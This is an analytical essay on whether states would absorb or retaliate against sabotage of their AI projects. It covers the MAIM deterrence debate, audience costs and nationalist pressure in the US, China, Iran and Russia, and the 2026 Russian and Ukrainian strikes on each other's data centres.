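Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, attribute states' restraint to the practical limits of hacking. A government that wants to hack back may have nothing ready, because it needs access to the right network and code written for that particular system. The defender can ruin months of preparation with one software update. States can plant code in advance, as Russia apparently did in American infrastructure, but the other side may find it. Even a prepared state will struggle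 to maintain its access through several rounds of retaliation.

The effects of cyberattacks tend to be modest. In 2015 hackers cut power to 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but only for several hours. NotPetya, malicious code that spread around the world in 2017, cost companies an estimated $10 billion, yet no government treated it as an act of war. A state that hacks back may also reveal the access it had been using to spy on the attacker.

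That leaves physical force, which governments have seldom used against hackers. Borghard and Lonergan found only two examples: American drone strikes on members of Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Neither target was a state that could hit back hard. Borghard and Lonergan accept that escalation becomes more likely when the stakes are high, and that governments may disagree about what counts as a costly attack.

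### Whether restraint would hold for AI

A successful attack on a frontier AI project would differ from most of the operations behind these findings. None of the 272 operations in the dataset scored above 6. An attack that corrupted months of training might score low on such a scale because it killed nobody and broke nothing, but the victim might lose a lead that it considered vital, and its leaders would judge the attack by that loss.

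Borghard and Lonergan expect delays for preparation to calm a crisis by giving leaders time to talk. In a race, however, if the attacker's own project keeps advancing, each week of waiting makes the loss worse, and leaders may turn to weapons that are ready to use. AI may also shorten the preparation. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon expects advanced AI to speed up the penetration of military networks.

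The wish to protect intelligence sources, however, should be stronger than usual. A state that has fallen behind needs to know how far ahead its rival is. If it uses its access to the rival's systems to retaliate, it may lose its best source of information about the project it fears.

*The Link between Cyberspace and Conflict* argues that the risk of escalation is greatest when a cyber operation affects a state's ability to fight, especially during a war. Its scenarios are hypothetical, but if the argument is right, an attack on a cluster running military AI would probably be more dangerous than one on a cluster training a commercial model, even if the machines were identical.

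Nuclear command systems offer a rough parallel, since a state that lost them might lose everything. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a wargame with 580 players in which some teams learned that their nuclear command systems could be hacked. Fear of being hacked gave them no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. The greater danger came from teams that could hack the enemy's systems and grew overconfident. So a threat to a decisive asset need not produce panic, although the game tested fear of an attack more than anger after one.

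The research suggests that a state will probably respond quietly to a first, limited cyberattack if it can repair the damage. There is much less reason to expect a quiet response to a missile strike, or to sabotage that makes a great power lose its lead.

### Whether a great power would accept sabotage

Several critics of MAIM, the proposal to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, doubt that a great power would tolerate such sabotage.

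Mazarr, recalling the objections that he and his RAND colleagues Rehman and Mueller made in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A smaller attack would leave the victim angry and still able to race. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can help even if the race continues, because the victim might avoid the riskiest research for fear of further attacks.

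Rehman and colleagues also object that a state has little reason to stop its project to avoid sabotage, since it loses the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences once it expected a strong response. Their answer depends on the attacker being willing to keep escalating, so it still matters how the victim would reply.

Critics such as Wildeford and Delaney also note that, under existing norms, governments regard training an AI model as legitimate and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They consider an attempt to dominate the world through ASI coercive in itself, and so regard sabotage as proportionate self-defence.

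Norms may well change, but the sabotage would pass without retaliation only if the attacked government itself accepted the new norm. It would probably deny seeking dominance and call itself the victim. Existing law would support it if the attacker had used force, since training a model is not an armed attack. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that MAIM can work only if the parties already believe in it, and that it otherwise risks escalation.

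In his chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that American and Chinese nuclear weapons should discourage either country from trying to cripple the other's AI industry, because even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is frightening. The nuclear threat stops being believable for smaller attacks, though the level of harm at which this happens is uncertain, and an attacker that hopes to stay anonymous may not worry about any threat. Threatening a tit-for-tat strike on the attacker's AI industry may not work either, because a state that is losing the race might gladly give up its own weaker project to damage the leader's.

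Wildeford and Delaney describe a bolder option, in which the United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. Such a commitment would be hard to make believable. Mueller observes that leaders dislike rigid promises, and that both American and Russian leaders have failed to carry out such threats in the past decade. He adds that some retaliation needs no promise, because it would serve the victim's interests after an attack. Cutting off a saboteur's access to chips might be an example.

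### Delaney's probabilities

Delaney puts numbers on the argument for the case in which China attacks an American project:

- a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built ASI;
- a 60% chance that China, believing this, would delay American AI development by at least six months through attacks;
- a 60% chance that the United States would then back down and not risk a world war.

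These multiply to about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). Backing down differs slightly from absorbing the attack, because Washington could punish China in a limited way and still agree to slow its research.

Delaney argues that the United States might acquiesce because its voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining supremacy through AI, and because a settlement could meet most of the country's aims. China might also agree to limit its own research, and American leaders could avoid an open retreat by saying that they were slowing down for safety, much as Assad did by saying that the bombed building was unused. The United States might instead escalate because Americans may see negotiation as weakness, engineers may move the work to protected sites, and Washington may take Chinese threats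 for a bluff. Delaney thinks that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

The estimates are personal judgements, and the steps affect one another. As Delaney says, China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. Suppose an American promise of retaliation halved both the chance of an attack and the chance of America backing down, to 30% each. The risk of an attack followed by an American refusal to back down would fall only from 17% to 15%, because the threat would prevent some attacks but make the remaining ones more dangerous by making America less likely to back down.

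### Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller's 2026 Rideout strategy would prepare the United States to absorb attacks by making the AI industry more resilient, which would lower *L*, the loss from another attack. If spare sites and chips cut that loss from 100 to 10 in the earlier example, retaliation would be worthwhile only if it raised the risk of war by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Frelinger and Mueller model their approach on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. They want the United States to protect the AI industry and also to develop ways of countering a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, so that falling behind for a time would not be a disaster. Rideout is meant to avoid a catastrophe during the race and leave leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

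Mazarr proposes adding a formal promise not to attack the other side's AI projects, while keeping a range of means for retaliation so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. A government with such means can more safely let a small attack pass, because its silence is less likely to look like helplessness.

Mueller describes the drawbacks of resilience in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues. The owner must pay for it before any attack, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Private companies own most American AI infrastructure and may resist spending money on duplicate sites or accepting slower work.

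Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, which relies on keeping AI projects vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja would take hardening and a refusal to negotiate as proof of hostile intent, so a state that followed Rideout to avoid a war might provoke the attack it was preparing to survive. Mueller thinks most protective measures pose little threat because they add nothing to a state's power to attack, but Hendrycks and Khoja fear what the protected project might produce.

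They disagree partly because they have different views of how suddenly ASI would arrive. Mazarr expects many small advances, unevenly spread, so that no single moment would give one country control over the others. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. A government that wants to be able to absorb an attack would do better to build spare capacity before a crisis, when a rival is less likely to mistake it for preparation to pull decisively ahead.

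## Nationalism and regime survival as pressures to retaliate

The comparison between absorbing an attack and answering it has so far counted only the costs to the country. The leader who decides also has a job to lose, and in some countries a life. Suppose that absorbing the attack would cost the leader *P* politically, in the same units as before. From the leader's point of view, answering is the better choice when

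$$(a-r)L + B + P > C + wW$$

In the first numerical example, a reply was worth making if it added less than one percentage point to the risk of war. If *P* is 40, the leader would accept an added risk of three percentage points. *P* can also be negative, when voters fear a war more than they resent the attack. The leader may then hold back even if a reply would benefit the country.

### Audience costs, rally effects and provocation

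An audience cost is the punishment a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public threat or commitment. In 1994, James Fearon made the idea central to the study of international crises. The risk of this punishment makes a public threat a sign that the leader is serious, but if the rival ignores the threat, the leader must either carry it out or be punished at home. A president who promised to answer any attack on American data centres, and then did nothing after one, would incur an audience cost.

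A rally effect is a jump in support for a leader during a foreign crisis. In Gallup's polls, George W. Bush's approval rose from 51% just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 90% about two weeks later. Rallies can help a leader go to war, but they can also make it easier to hold back. Jimmy Carter's approval rose from about a third to around 60% after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, although he was negotiating rather than fighting. By the next summer the hostages were still captive and he had lost the added support.

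An American president might now get less help from a rally in public support. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* found in a survey experiment that the threat from China did not significantly reduce hostility between supporters of the two parties. Partisan hostility is a different measure from presidential approval, but a president whose opponents stay hostile has less freedom to delay retaliation.

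Provocation occurs when a threat or attack makes its target more determined to resist. Theories of coercion normally assume the opposite, that people give way as the harm from resisting grows. MAIM relies on a similar assumption, that a sabotaged state will slow down rather than race harder.

### Whether an attack provokes the public

*Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) tested the assumption on 1,761 Americans recruited online in February 2016. Everyone read about a tense dispute with China over American military access to the East China Sea. One group read nothing more, while another also read that China had deliberately shot down an American plane and killed the pilot.

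| Respondents willing to | No incident | Plane shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Use force to assert American claims | 40% | 64% |
| Accept at least a low risk of war | 42% | 58% |
| Accept some economic cost | 57% | 66% |
| Accept some military deaths | 27% | 38% |

The attack also made respondents think that China's intentions were more aggressive, so some of them may have learned that China was more dangerous. To separate this from anger, the researchers told two other groups about a Chinese pilot who made several reckless passes at an American plane. In one version the planes narrowly missed each other, and in the other they collided on the third pass and the American died. The Chinese pilot behaved the same way in both, but support for force was 46% after the near miss and 58% after the collision. Tolerance of economic costs was also higher after the collision, but the increases in tolerance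 of military deaths and the risk of war were small enough to be due to chance.

A fifth group read that an American pilot had died in a storm on a routine exercise, and this did not make them more willing to stand firm. A loss seems to provoke people when a rival inflicts it. Those who read of the attack or the collision gave more weight to punishing China and honouring the pilot.

Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang infer from past crises that incidents are more provocative when they look deliberate, public, insulting and damaging, and above all when people die. An apology makes them less provocative. An open missile strike that killed technicians at a data centre would have most of these features, while a corrupted training run would have almost none. The MAIM proposal to put data centres in remote places might therefore reduce the pressure to retaliate as well as deaths.

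Public pressure to retaliate can build even when the cause of an incident is uncertain. Americans were outraged when the warship *Maine* sank in Havana harbour in 1898, although nobody knew whether Spain had attacked it. If a data centre burned down during a crisis, it could provoke similar outrage before investigators had finished their work.

### How Chinese respondents judge threats and inaction

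China has no competitive national elections, but its citizens judge their leaders' conduct abroad. *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li and Chen, 2018) reports a 2014 survey of 3,261 Chinese internet users that repeated an American experiment by the political scientist Michael Tomz. Respondents read that one country had invaded another. In one version China stayed out, and in the others it threatened or used force and then backed down.

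In China, backing down from a verbal threat raised disapproval by 12 percentage points compared with staying out. Tomz had found a 16-point rise in the United States. The gap between the countries was wider when the government had used force and lost soldiers before retreating, with disapproval rising 13 points in China and 32 in the United States. Chinese leaders thus seem freer to back down after a conflict has begun. Another 2,114 people read about a UN peacekeeping mission, and disapproval rose by about 9 points if China broke a promise to take part or withdrew early. Most of those who objected said this damaged the country's reputation.

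The wording of a threat also affects whether the public accepts restraint. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments on Chinese respondents, conducted between October 2015 and March 2016. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, but vague tough talk raised approval even when the government did nothing afterwards. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint now by promising success later. A government drafting a public warning about attacks on its AI projects therefore has reason to keep it vague, which satisfies the public without committing the government to a missile strike, although a rival may not believe the warning.

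Leaders take a greater risk when they talk tough about an attack that has already happened. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, found that Chinese leaders who call a foreign act a provocation lose approval if they then fail to act. Part of the evidence comes from two American naval patrols, in October 2015 and January 2016, which Washington considered innocuous but Chinese state media denounced as provocative. Weiss (2016) reported in *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea* that approval of the government dipped after each patrol.

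### From opinion to a leader's decision

A survey can show that people would disapprove of inaction, but not how much a leader would fear their disapproval. The respondents were internet users answering hypothetical questions, and the Chinese samples were younger, better educated and more urban than the country's population. Support for force in a dispute over airspace also doesn't mean that people would demand a strike on a nuclear power.

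Audience costs have much less support in the records of real crises than in the experiments. Critics who searched the crises since 1945 found hardly any examples of the mechanism. Leaders mostly avoid threats that would limit their later choices, and citizens seem to care more about the outcome than about whether a leader kept his word. When Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American plane and killed its pilot in October 1962, John F. Kennedy resisted military advisers who wanted to strike back, and settled the crisis by negotiation.

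Leaders can also use public anger to justify what they already want to do. American officials built support for a larger role in Vietnam by citing an attack in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964 that never happened. Across 22 foreign crises and disputes between 1949 and 2020, China was more likely to escalate after the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had presented the issue as more important. This pattern is at least as consistent with the government preparing citizens for escalation as with citizens pressuring the government to escalate. An analyst who sees furious editorials after an attack on a Chinese AI project should ask whether the government ordered them before concluding that Beijing has to retaliate.

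### How China manages nationalist anger

Beijing has long managed public anger by allowing some nationalist protests and stopping others. According to ChinaFile's summary of *Powerful Patriots*, Weiss's book on the subject, the government allowed anti-American demonstrations in 1999 and repressed them in 2001. It tolerated anti-Japanese protests in 1985, 2005 and 2012 but banned them in 1990 and 1996, and it has never allowed protests over Taiwan, the issue nationalists care about most.

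In 2001, a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with an American spy plane near Hainan, and the American crew landed on Chinese soil. The crisis had nearly everything that provokes people, but China released the 24 crew members after holding them for 11 days, once the United States had sent a letter saying that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death.

Controlling protest also sends a message abroad. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that street protests are dangerous to an authoritarian government because they are hard to repress and may threaten its stability. Leaders who allow them show that they would find it difficult to concede, while leaders who stifle them suggest that they want to compromise. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, extends the argument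 to online anger, which helped China deter the Philippines from resisting its seizure of Scarborough Shoal in 2012. Chubb argues that the state's visible management of this anger also mattered, because it assured the Philippines that China would carry out its threats only if it met resistance.

In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston surveyed Chinese opinion on an imaginary conflict with Japan. Their results suggest that leaders could soften public demands for force by threatening economic sanctions, appealing to China's peaceful identity or accepting UN mediation. A Chinese government that wanted to calm the public after the sabotage of a data centre could use the same means.

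### Iran after the killing of Ali Khamenei

Ali Khamenei had led Iran for two decades when Stuxnet was discovered, and few Iranian politicians could openly attack him for playing it down. An Israeli air strike killed him on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Israel and the United States. The armed forces publicly vowed revenge. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, met during the war, and on 9 March Iran announced that Khamenei's son Mojtaba would succeed him.

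The new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, inherited the office without his father's long-established authority. Most of the visible pressure has since fallen on the officials who deal with the United States. *Iran's fractious power struggle* (Hilotin, 2026) describes hardliners accusing "compromisers" of betrayal over the ceasefire. *Iran's far-right accuses Pezeshkian, Ghalibaf, Aragchi of staging coup* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that radicals accused the president, the speaker of parliament and the foreign minister of plotting a "soft coup" while Khamenei stayed out of view.

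Parliament, which had earlier passed laws restricting nuclear inspections, became one of the hardliners' platforms. *Iran's Clerical Regime Fractures Over Survival Strategies* (Bolurchi, 2026) reports that in June 96 members, about a third of the chamber, publicly denounced any negotiation with the United States. *Tehran's Infighting Tests Mojtaba Khamenei's Authority as Hardliners Turn on His Negotiators* (Kia, 2026) reports that in September hardliners turned on the negotiators again over the foreign minister's contacts in New York. Both accounts come from the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group that has reason to play up divisions in a government it wants to fall.

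Even if these reports are accurate, hardliners are making a settlement more dangerous for the people who negotiate it but have not prevented contact with Washington. An unseen leader may even find this convenient, since his negotiators take the blame.

It is harder to say what ordinary Iranians wanted. Vast crowds attended Khamenei's funeral in July. The Iranian news agency Fars claimed more than 41 million mourners, a disputed figure, and Al Jazeera reported 12 million in Tehran alone. But the Revolutionary Guards helped organise the event, and people can mourn a leader without wanting another war. Some opponents of the government celebrated his death. The anger of 2026 followed the killing of a head of state, so it is weak evidence of how Iranians would react to the loss of a computing cluster.

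### Russia's pro-war critics

In Russia, too, some of the loudest pressure to retaliate comes from people who think the government is too soft. During the army's retreats in autumn 2022, nationalist bloggers and commentators accused it of incompetence and called for harsher attacks on Ukraine. On 8 October an explosion damaged the bridge between Russia and Crimea, a project closely associated with Vladimir Putin. Two days later Russia fired missiles at cities across Ukraine, and Putin described the strikes as retaliation for the explosion. Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia had begun preparing the strikes before the bridge was hit, which would mean that the explosion was more a justification for them than their cause.

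The Kremlin has also shown that it can silence such critics. In July 2023 police arrested Igor Girkin, a former commander in eastern Ukraine who had mocked Putin's conduct of the war, and a court later sent him to prison. Public opinion has also given Putin latitude. The independent Levada Center measured his approval at 71% in February 2022 and 83% a month later, after the invasion, although some Russians may hesitate to criticise him to a pollster.

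### Attacks the public never hears about

Secret sabotage doesn't create public pressure to retaliate. If only a few officials know that someone corrupted a training run, the leader can ignore it, complain privately or retaliate covertly without political damage. The attacker can help by keeping quiet, as Israel did after bombing the Syrian reactor. Weiss gave the US similar advice about the South China Sea in 2016, warning that the more it boasted of a Chinese defeat, the more pressure Chinese leaders would feel to respond.

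Private messages are safer than public ones for a state that uses sabotage as a warning, as MAIM proposes. The rival's leaders need to know who interfered with their project and why, but they will find it easier to slow down if their citizens do not know about the sabotage.

Even if a leader hides an attack from the public, generals, intelligence chiefs and company executives still know about it. In an authoritarian state, these may be the people most able to remove the leader, and they may know exactly how much the project has lost. The secret can also come out, perhaps when a domestic rival or the attacker chooses to reveal it. The leader would then have to explain both the damage and the decision to hide it.

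### AI as a source of national prestige

Leaders in Russia, China and the United States have all tied AI to national standing. In September 2017 Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Two months earlier China's State Council had published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Trump had also hosted the White House announcement of Stargate, a data-centre venture that its backers valued at up to $500 billion.

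None of these statements threatens retaliation, so they create no audience cost in Fearon's sense, but they give citizens a standard for judging failure. If sabotage makes a flagship project miss its date, the leader can say nothing and look incompetent, or blame a rival and face demands to respond. Foreign sabotage is a better excuse than faulty chips, so blaming a rival is tempting even when the evidence is poor.

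Prestige can also make restraint easier. A government can answer the humiliation by releasing a new model or announcing a larger data centre, neither of which harms the attacker. Weiss and Dafoe found that promises of future success make restraint more popular, which suggests that this could work in China, at least until the public expects results.

The experiments described planes, invasions and peacekeepers, not data centres, so it is uncertain how strongly citizens would identify with a damaged AI project. Many Americans object to data centres near their homes, and they might not treat the loss of a company's building as a national insult unless people had died in it.

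## Striking the attacker's own AI data centres and companies

The most obvious target for a government retaliating against an attack is the attacker's own AI industry. The closest real case came in autumn 2026, when Russia bombed Ukrainian data centres and Ukraine then bombed Russian ones. Neither country was trying to stop a frontier AI project, but two of the buildings Ukraine hit housed supercomputers that the company Yandex uses to train its AI models.

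### Russia's strikes in September

On 23 September Russian drones damaged data centres and network equipment in Kyiv, and about 100,000 households in and around the city had trouble getting online. The internet provider Utels reconnected most of its customers within about two hours, while another, Pautina, temporarily lost nearly half its network (Antoniuk, 2026, *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*). Two days later Russia hit an office building containing a data centre of the telecoms company Datagroup, which kept its services running from backup sites. On 26 September a strike shut down a Cosmonova data centre and interrupted several television channels.

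Russia's Defence Ministry said the centres processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian army. The next day it posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox", according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Ukraine's foreign minister said Moscow wanted to cut off the networks that carry air-raid alerts.

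The strikes continued into October. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Photos show aftermath after Russia destroys another data center in Kyiv* (2026) reported that the owner of the dline.ua centre in Kyiv confirmed its destruction on 1 October. In *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, Antoniuk (2026) counted at least six centres damaged in the September attacks. By 8 October Russia had damaged or destroyed centres belonging to at least eight companies. They mostly served internet providers, web hosts and broadcasters rather than AI developers.

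### Ukraine's reply in October

Ukraine's first target was Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which runs a search engine, a taxi service and a cloud business. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports five Ukrainian strikes within eleven days, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center* describes a sixth later that month.

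| Date | Target | Purpose of the site | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | Housed two supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov | Fire and complete shutdown |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Russia's largest data centre, at 63 megawatts | Several modules disabled |
| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | Housed a third supercomputer, Galushkin | Complete shutdown |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo | Unfinished AI hub for about 120,000 servers | Damaged building, extent unclear |
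| 18 October | VKontakte's provider, St Petersburg | Served Russia's main social network | Outages |
| Late October | Finance Ministry, Gorodets | Reportedly held tax records and other state registers | Damage, extent unclear |

The three Yandex sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) puts the facilities hit in October at roughly 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity. That figure seems to date from 12 October, so it probably covers only the Yandex sites.

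Yandex had rehearsed the loss of one of its six data centres, but Ukraine hit three in four days. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers, and the company has not disclosed how many the strikes affected. People had trouble paying, ordering food and booking taxis, and some commercial courts reportedly postponed hearings. A month later most services were working again, and Yandex had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud customers' data. It said the rest was permanently lost. The newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs could take up to six months.

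Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, confirmed the attack on its data centre in Balakovo but said its systems were working normally. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026) reports that the drones killed one person in the city and damaged several homes. The centre was due to open in early 2027 with the country's most powerful supercomputer. Unnamed experts cited by the regional Russian news site Южный федеральный in *Атака БПЛА на ЦОД Сбербанка в Балакове грозит убытками* (2026) estimated that repairs would cost 5 to 25 billion roubles (about $60 million to $300 million). The same article puts the loss of a single module at about 17 billion roubles, so the range is wide mainly because outsiders know little about the damage.

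### How much AI work Russia lost

Nobody outside Yandex can say with confidence what happened to the three supercomputers. In mid-October four specialists told the science outlet T-invariant that they were convinced the strikes had seriously damaged Yandex's computing equipment. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026) reproduces their reasoning. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, which could have carried soot from the fires onto the circuit boards. Soot conducts electricity, so it can short-circuit them. Cleaning the machines might take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips might take years because Russia struggles to buy them.

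On 26 October Yandex said that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites (Meduza, *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site*, 2026). The specialists were inferring damage from the design of the buildings. Yandex could inspect the machines, but it had customers and investors to reassure. Even by its own account, Yandex was still installing the machines 18 days after the first strike, so it probably lost at least a few weeks of training.

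Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist, told the Associated Press that the strikes put Russia far behind in the AI race, though it was already well behind the United States and China and short of chips and electricity. Russia's most powerful publicly known supercomputer, Chervonenkis, ranked 19th in the world in 2021, before the chip boom that followed ChatGPT. Losing a few weeks would harm a country close to the lead much more.

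The attack on Balakovo is in one way a better model for AI sabotage than the attacks on Yandex. Ukraine hit an unfinished centre, which may have delayed a future supercomputer with little disruption to the bank's customers. An attacker that wanted to slow a rival without enraging its public might also prefer a building site, although such a strike can still kill, as it did in Balakovo.

### Both leaders' claims to be answering

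According to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026), President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 8 October that Ukraine always responds in kind and had hit a Russian data centre because Russia was hitting Ukrainian ones. He was also speaking about Russian attacks on Pryluky and Kramatorsk that had killed about 60 people, including five children in Pryluky. He said Ukraine would respond to those attacks too, but would never target children. A government can respond in kind more readily to an attack on a building than to the mass killing of civilians.

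A week later Vladimir Putin said of Ukraine, "They took the first step and we began to answer," according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026). He was speaking to a business association, in reply to the founder of Wildberries, an online retailer whose warehouses Ukraine had bombed, and his answer also mentioned energy sites and data centres. Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026) notes that he may have meant either side's attacks on data centres.

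Russia struck data centres first. It was hitting Ukrainian ones by 23 September, 15 days before Ukraine hit Sasovo, and its Defence Ministry took credit. Putin's claim makes more sense if he was counting from the attacks on warehouses that summer. Ukraine could in turn count from Russia's bombing of its power stations in 2022. Leaders in an AI conflict could likewise choose a starting point, such as a stolen model or a chip embargo, rather than counting from the first act of sabotage.

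### What Russia did next

On 10 October, two days after the first strike on Yandex, Russia hit a data centre run by the provider Tenet in Odesa and a UkrSibbank facility in Kyiv. On 19 October, a ballistic missile destroyed a Datagroup data centre. The New Voice of Ukraine reported that the company was again serving its customers from backup sites (*Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center*, 2026).

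The exchange continued in December. The Russian Defence Ministry said that on 3 December its drones had hit a data centre in the Vyshhorod district, near Kyiv, and two electrical substations that supplied arms makers. 第一财经's *俄国防部称打击乌数据中心、无人机工厂及船只* (2026) carried the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's report of the announcement.

Ukraine's reply therefore failed to stop the strikes on its own data centres. It is harder to tell whether the reply made the strikes worse, because Russia had destroyed the dline.ua centre before Ukraine responded and might have gone on hitting such buildings anyway.

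### Why a government would reply in kind

Retaliation in kind is easy to explain. Allies and voters can compare two data centres more easily than a data centre and a port, and the attacker can see which act provoked the retaliation. The attacker may then infer that if it stops, the other side will too.

The comparison is less convincing when the targets differ greatly in size. Several of the Ukrainian centres were in city office buildings, while Kaluga was the largest data centre in Russia. The Tom's Hardware article *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* called the Kaluga strike a "dramatic escalation", even though Russia had already struck Ukrainian data centres.

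An attack on a state's data centre does not by itself make it lawful to strike one of the attacker's in return. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which forbids reprisals against civilian objects. An army may attack a data centre only if the centre contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A Russian centre that served both the army and a taxi app might qualify, but Russia's earlier strikes alone would not justify hitting it.

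In an AI race, retaliating in kind can also cancel the attacker's gain. Suppose country A is three months behind country B and sabotages B's project, setting it back six months. A is now three months ahead. If B retaliates and sets A back six months as well, B regains its three-month lead. An attacker that expected this would have little to gain by striking first.

This reasoning assumes that the attacker wanted to win. A saboteur that feared superintelligence might be content for both projects to lose six months. And if the two rivals damaged each other's data centres, a third country that stayed out of the exchange would gain six months on both.

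### Unequal exposure

Russia was more exposed to this kind of attack than Ukraine. Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in allied European countries, which Russia could not bomb without attacking members of the European Union and probably of NATO. Russia requires companies to store data inside the country. As Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press, this makes the data easier to take down, and Russia also has too few air defences for such a large country. Ukraine had no AI industry comparable to Yandex's, so hitting every data centre in Kyiv would have removed less AI training capacity than Ukraine threatened at Sasovo.

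UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet that draws largely on Russian reporting, says in *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad* that the strikes have led some companies to seek backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, and that the Russian government is considering AI data centres there. Data centre space in Russia is scarce, with only about 50 megawatts reportedly free in Moscow.

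The imbalance between the United States and China is larger. Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the world's largest. If China destroyed Colossus 2, the United States would have to destroy about 14 sites with Horinger's capacity to remove as much computing capacity.

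It is not obvious what an equal reply would be. Suppose, using invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, that the United States had 100 units of computing power and China had 10, and that a Chinese attack destroyed 5 American units.

| American reply | Chinese units destroyed | Share of Chinese total |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the same amount | 5 | 50% |
| Destroy the same share | 0.5 | 5% |

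American officials could honestly describe destroying either half of China's computing power or 5% of it as proportionate. Chinese leaders would probably see the loss of half as an attempt to finish off their AI industry, and might respond with something worse. A 5% loss would look more like a matching penalty, but Americans might think it too weak if they had lost ten times as many chips as China did.

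Comparing capacity also leaves out how fast each country could recover. Epoch AI notes that China has abundant energy but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, so China would probably find it harder to replace lost chips than lost power. The United States could lose more computing capacity than China and still have more left. However, its best chips come largely from factories in Taiwan, which China could blockade. American companies also run many data centres abroad, including the Amazon sites that Iran hit in the Gulf, and Chinese companies rent computing capacity in South-East Asia. A strike on any of these foreign sites would hit a third country's territory.

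A weaker country that is losing the AI race anyway may fear retaliation in kind less than its potential losses would suggest, as Mueller noted of tit-for-tat threats. The leading country would then need to threaten something the attacker valued more.

### Hurting companies without bombs

A government can also target the attacker's AI companies through export bans, antitrust cases, expulsion from its market or the detention of staff. China used versions of all four in 2025 and 2026, though in response to tariffs, technology controls and foreign takeovers rather than sabotage.

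A government that has lost a data centre could open an antitrust case against the attacking country's companies within days and later drop it in exchange for compensation. On 4 February 2025, for example, as a new American tariff took effect, China's market regulator announced an investigation of Google. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had dropped the case. That same week the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antimonopoly law, and in October it opened a case against the chip designer Qualcomm. On 1 November the White House said that China would end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce.

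Expelling a company from a country's market costs it more. The Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator told the country's largest technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In January 2026 Reuters reported that the authorities had told Chinese companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms.

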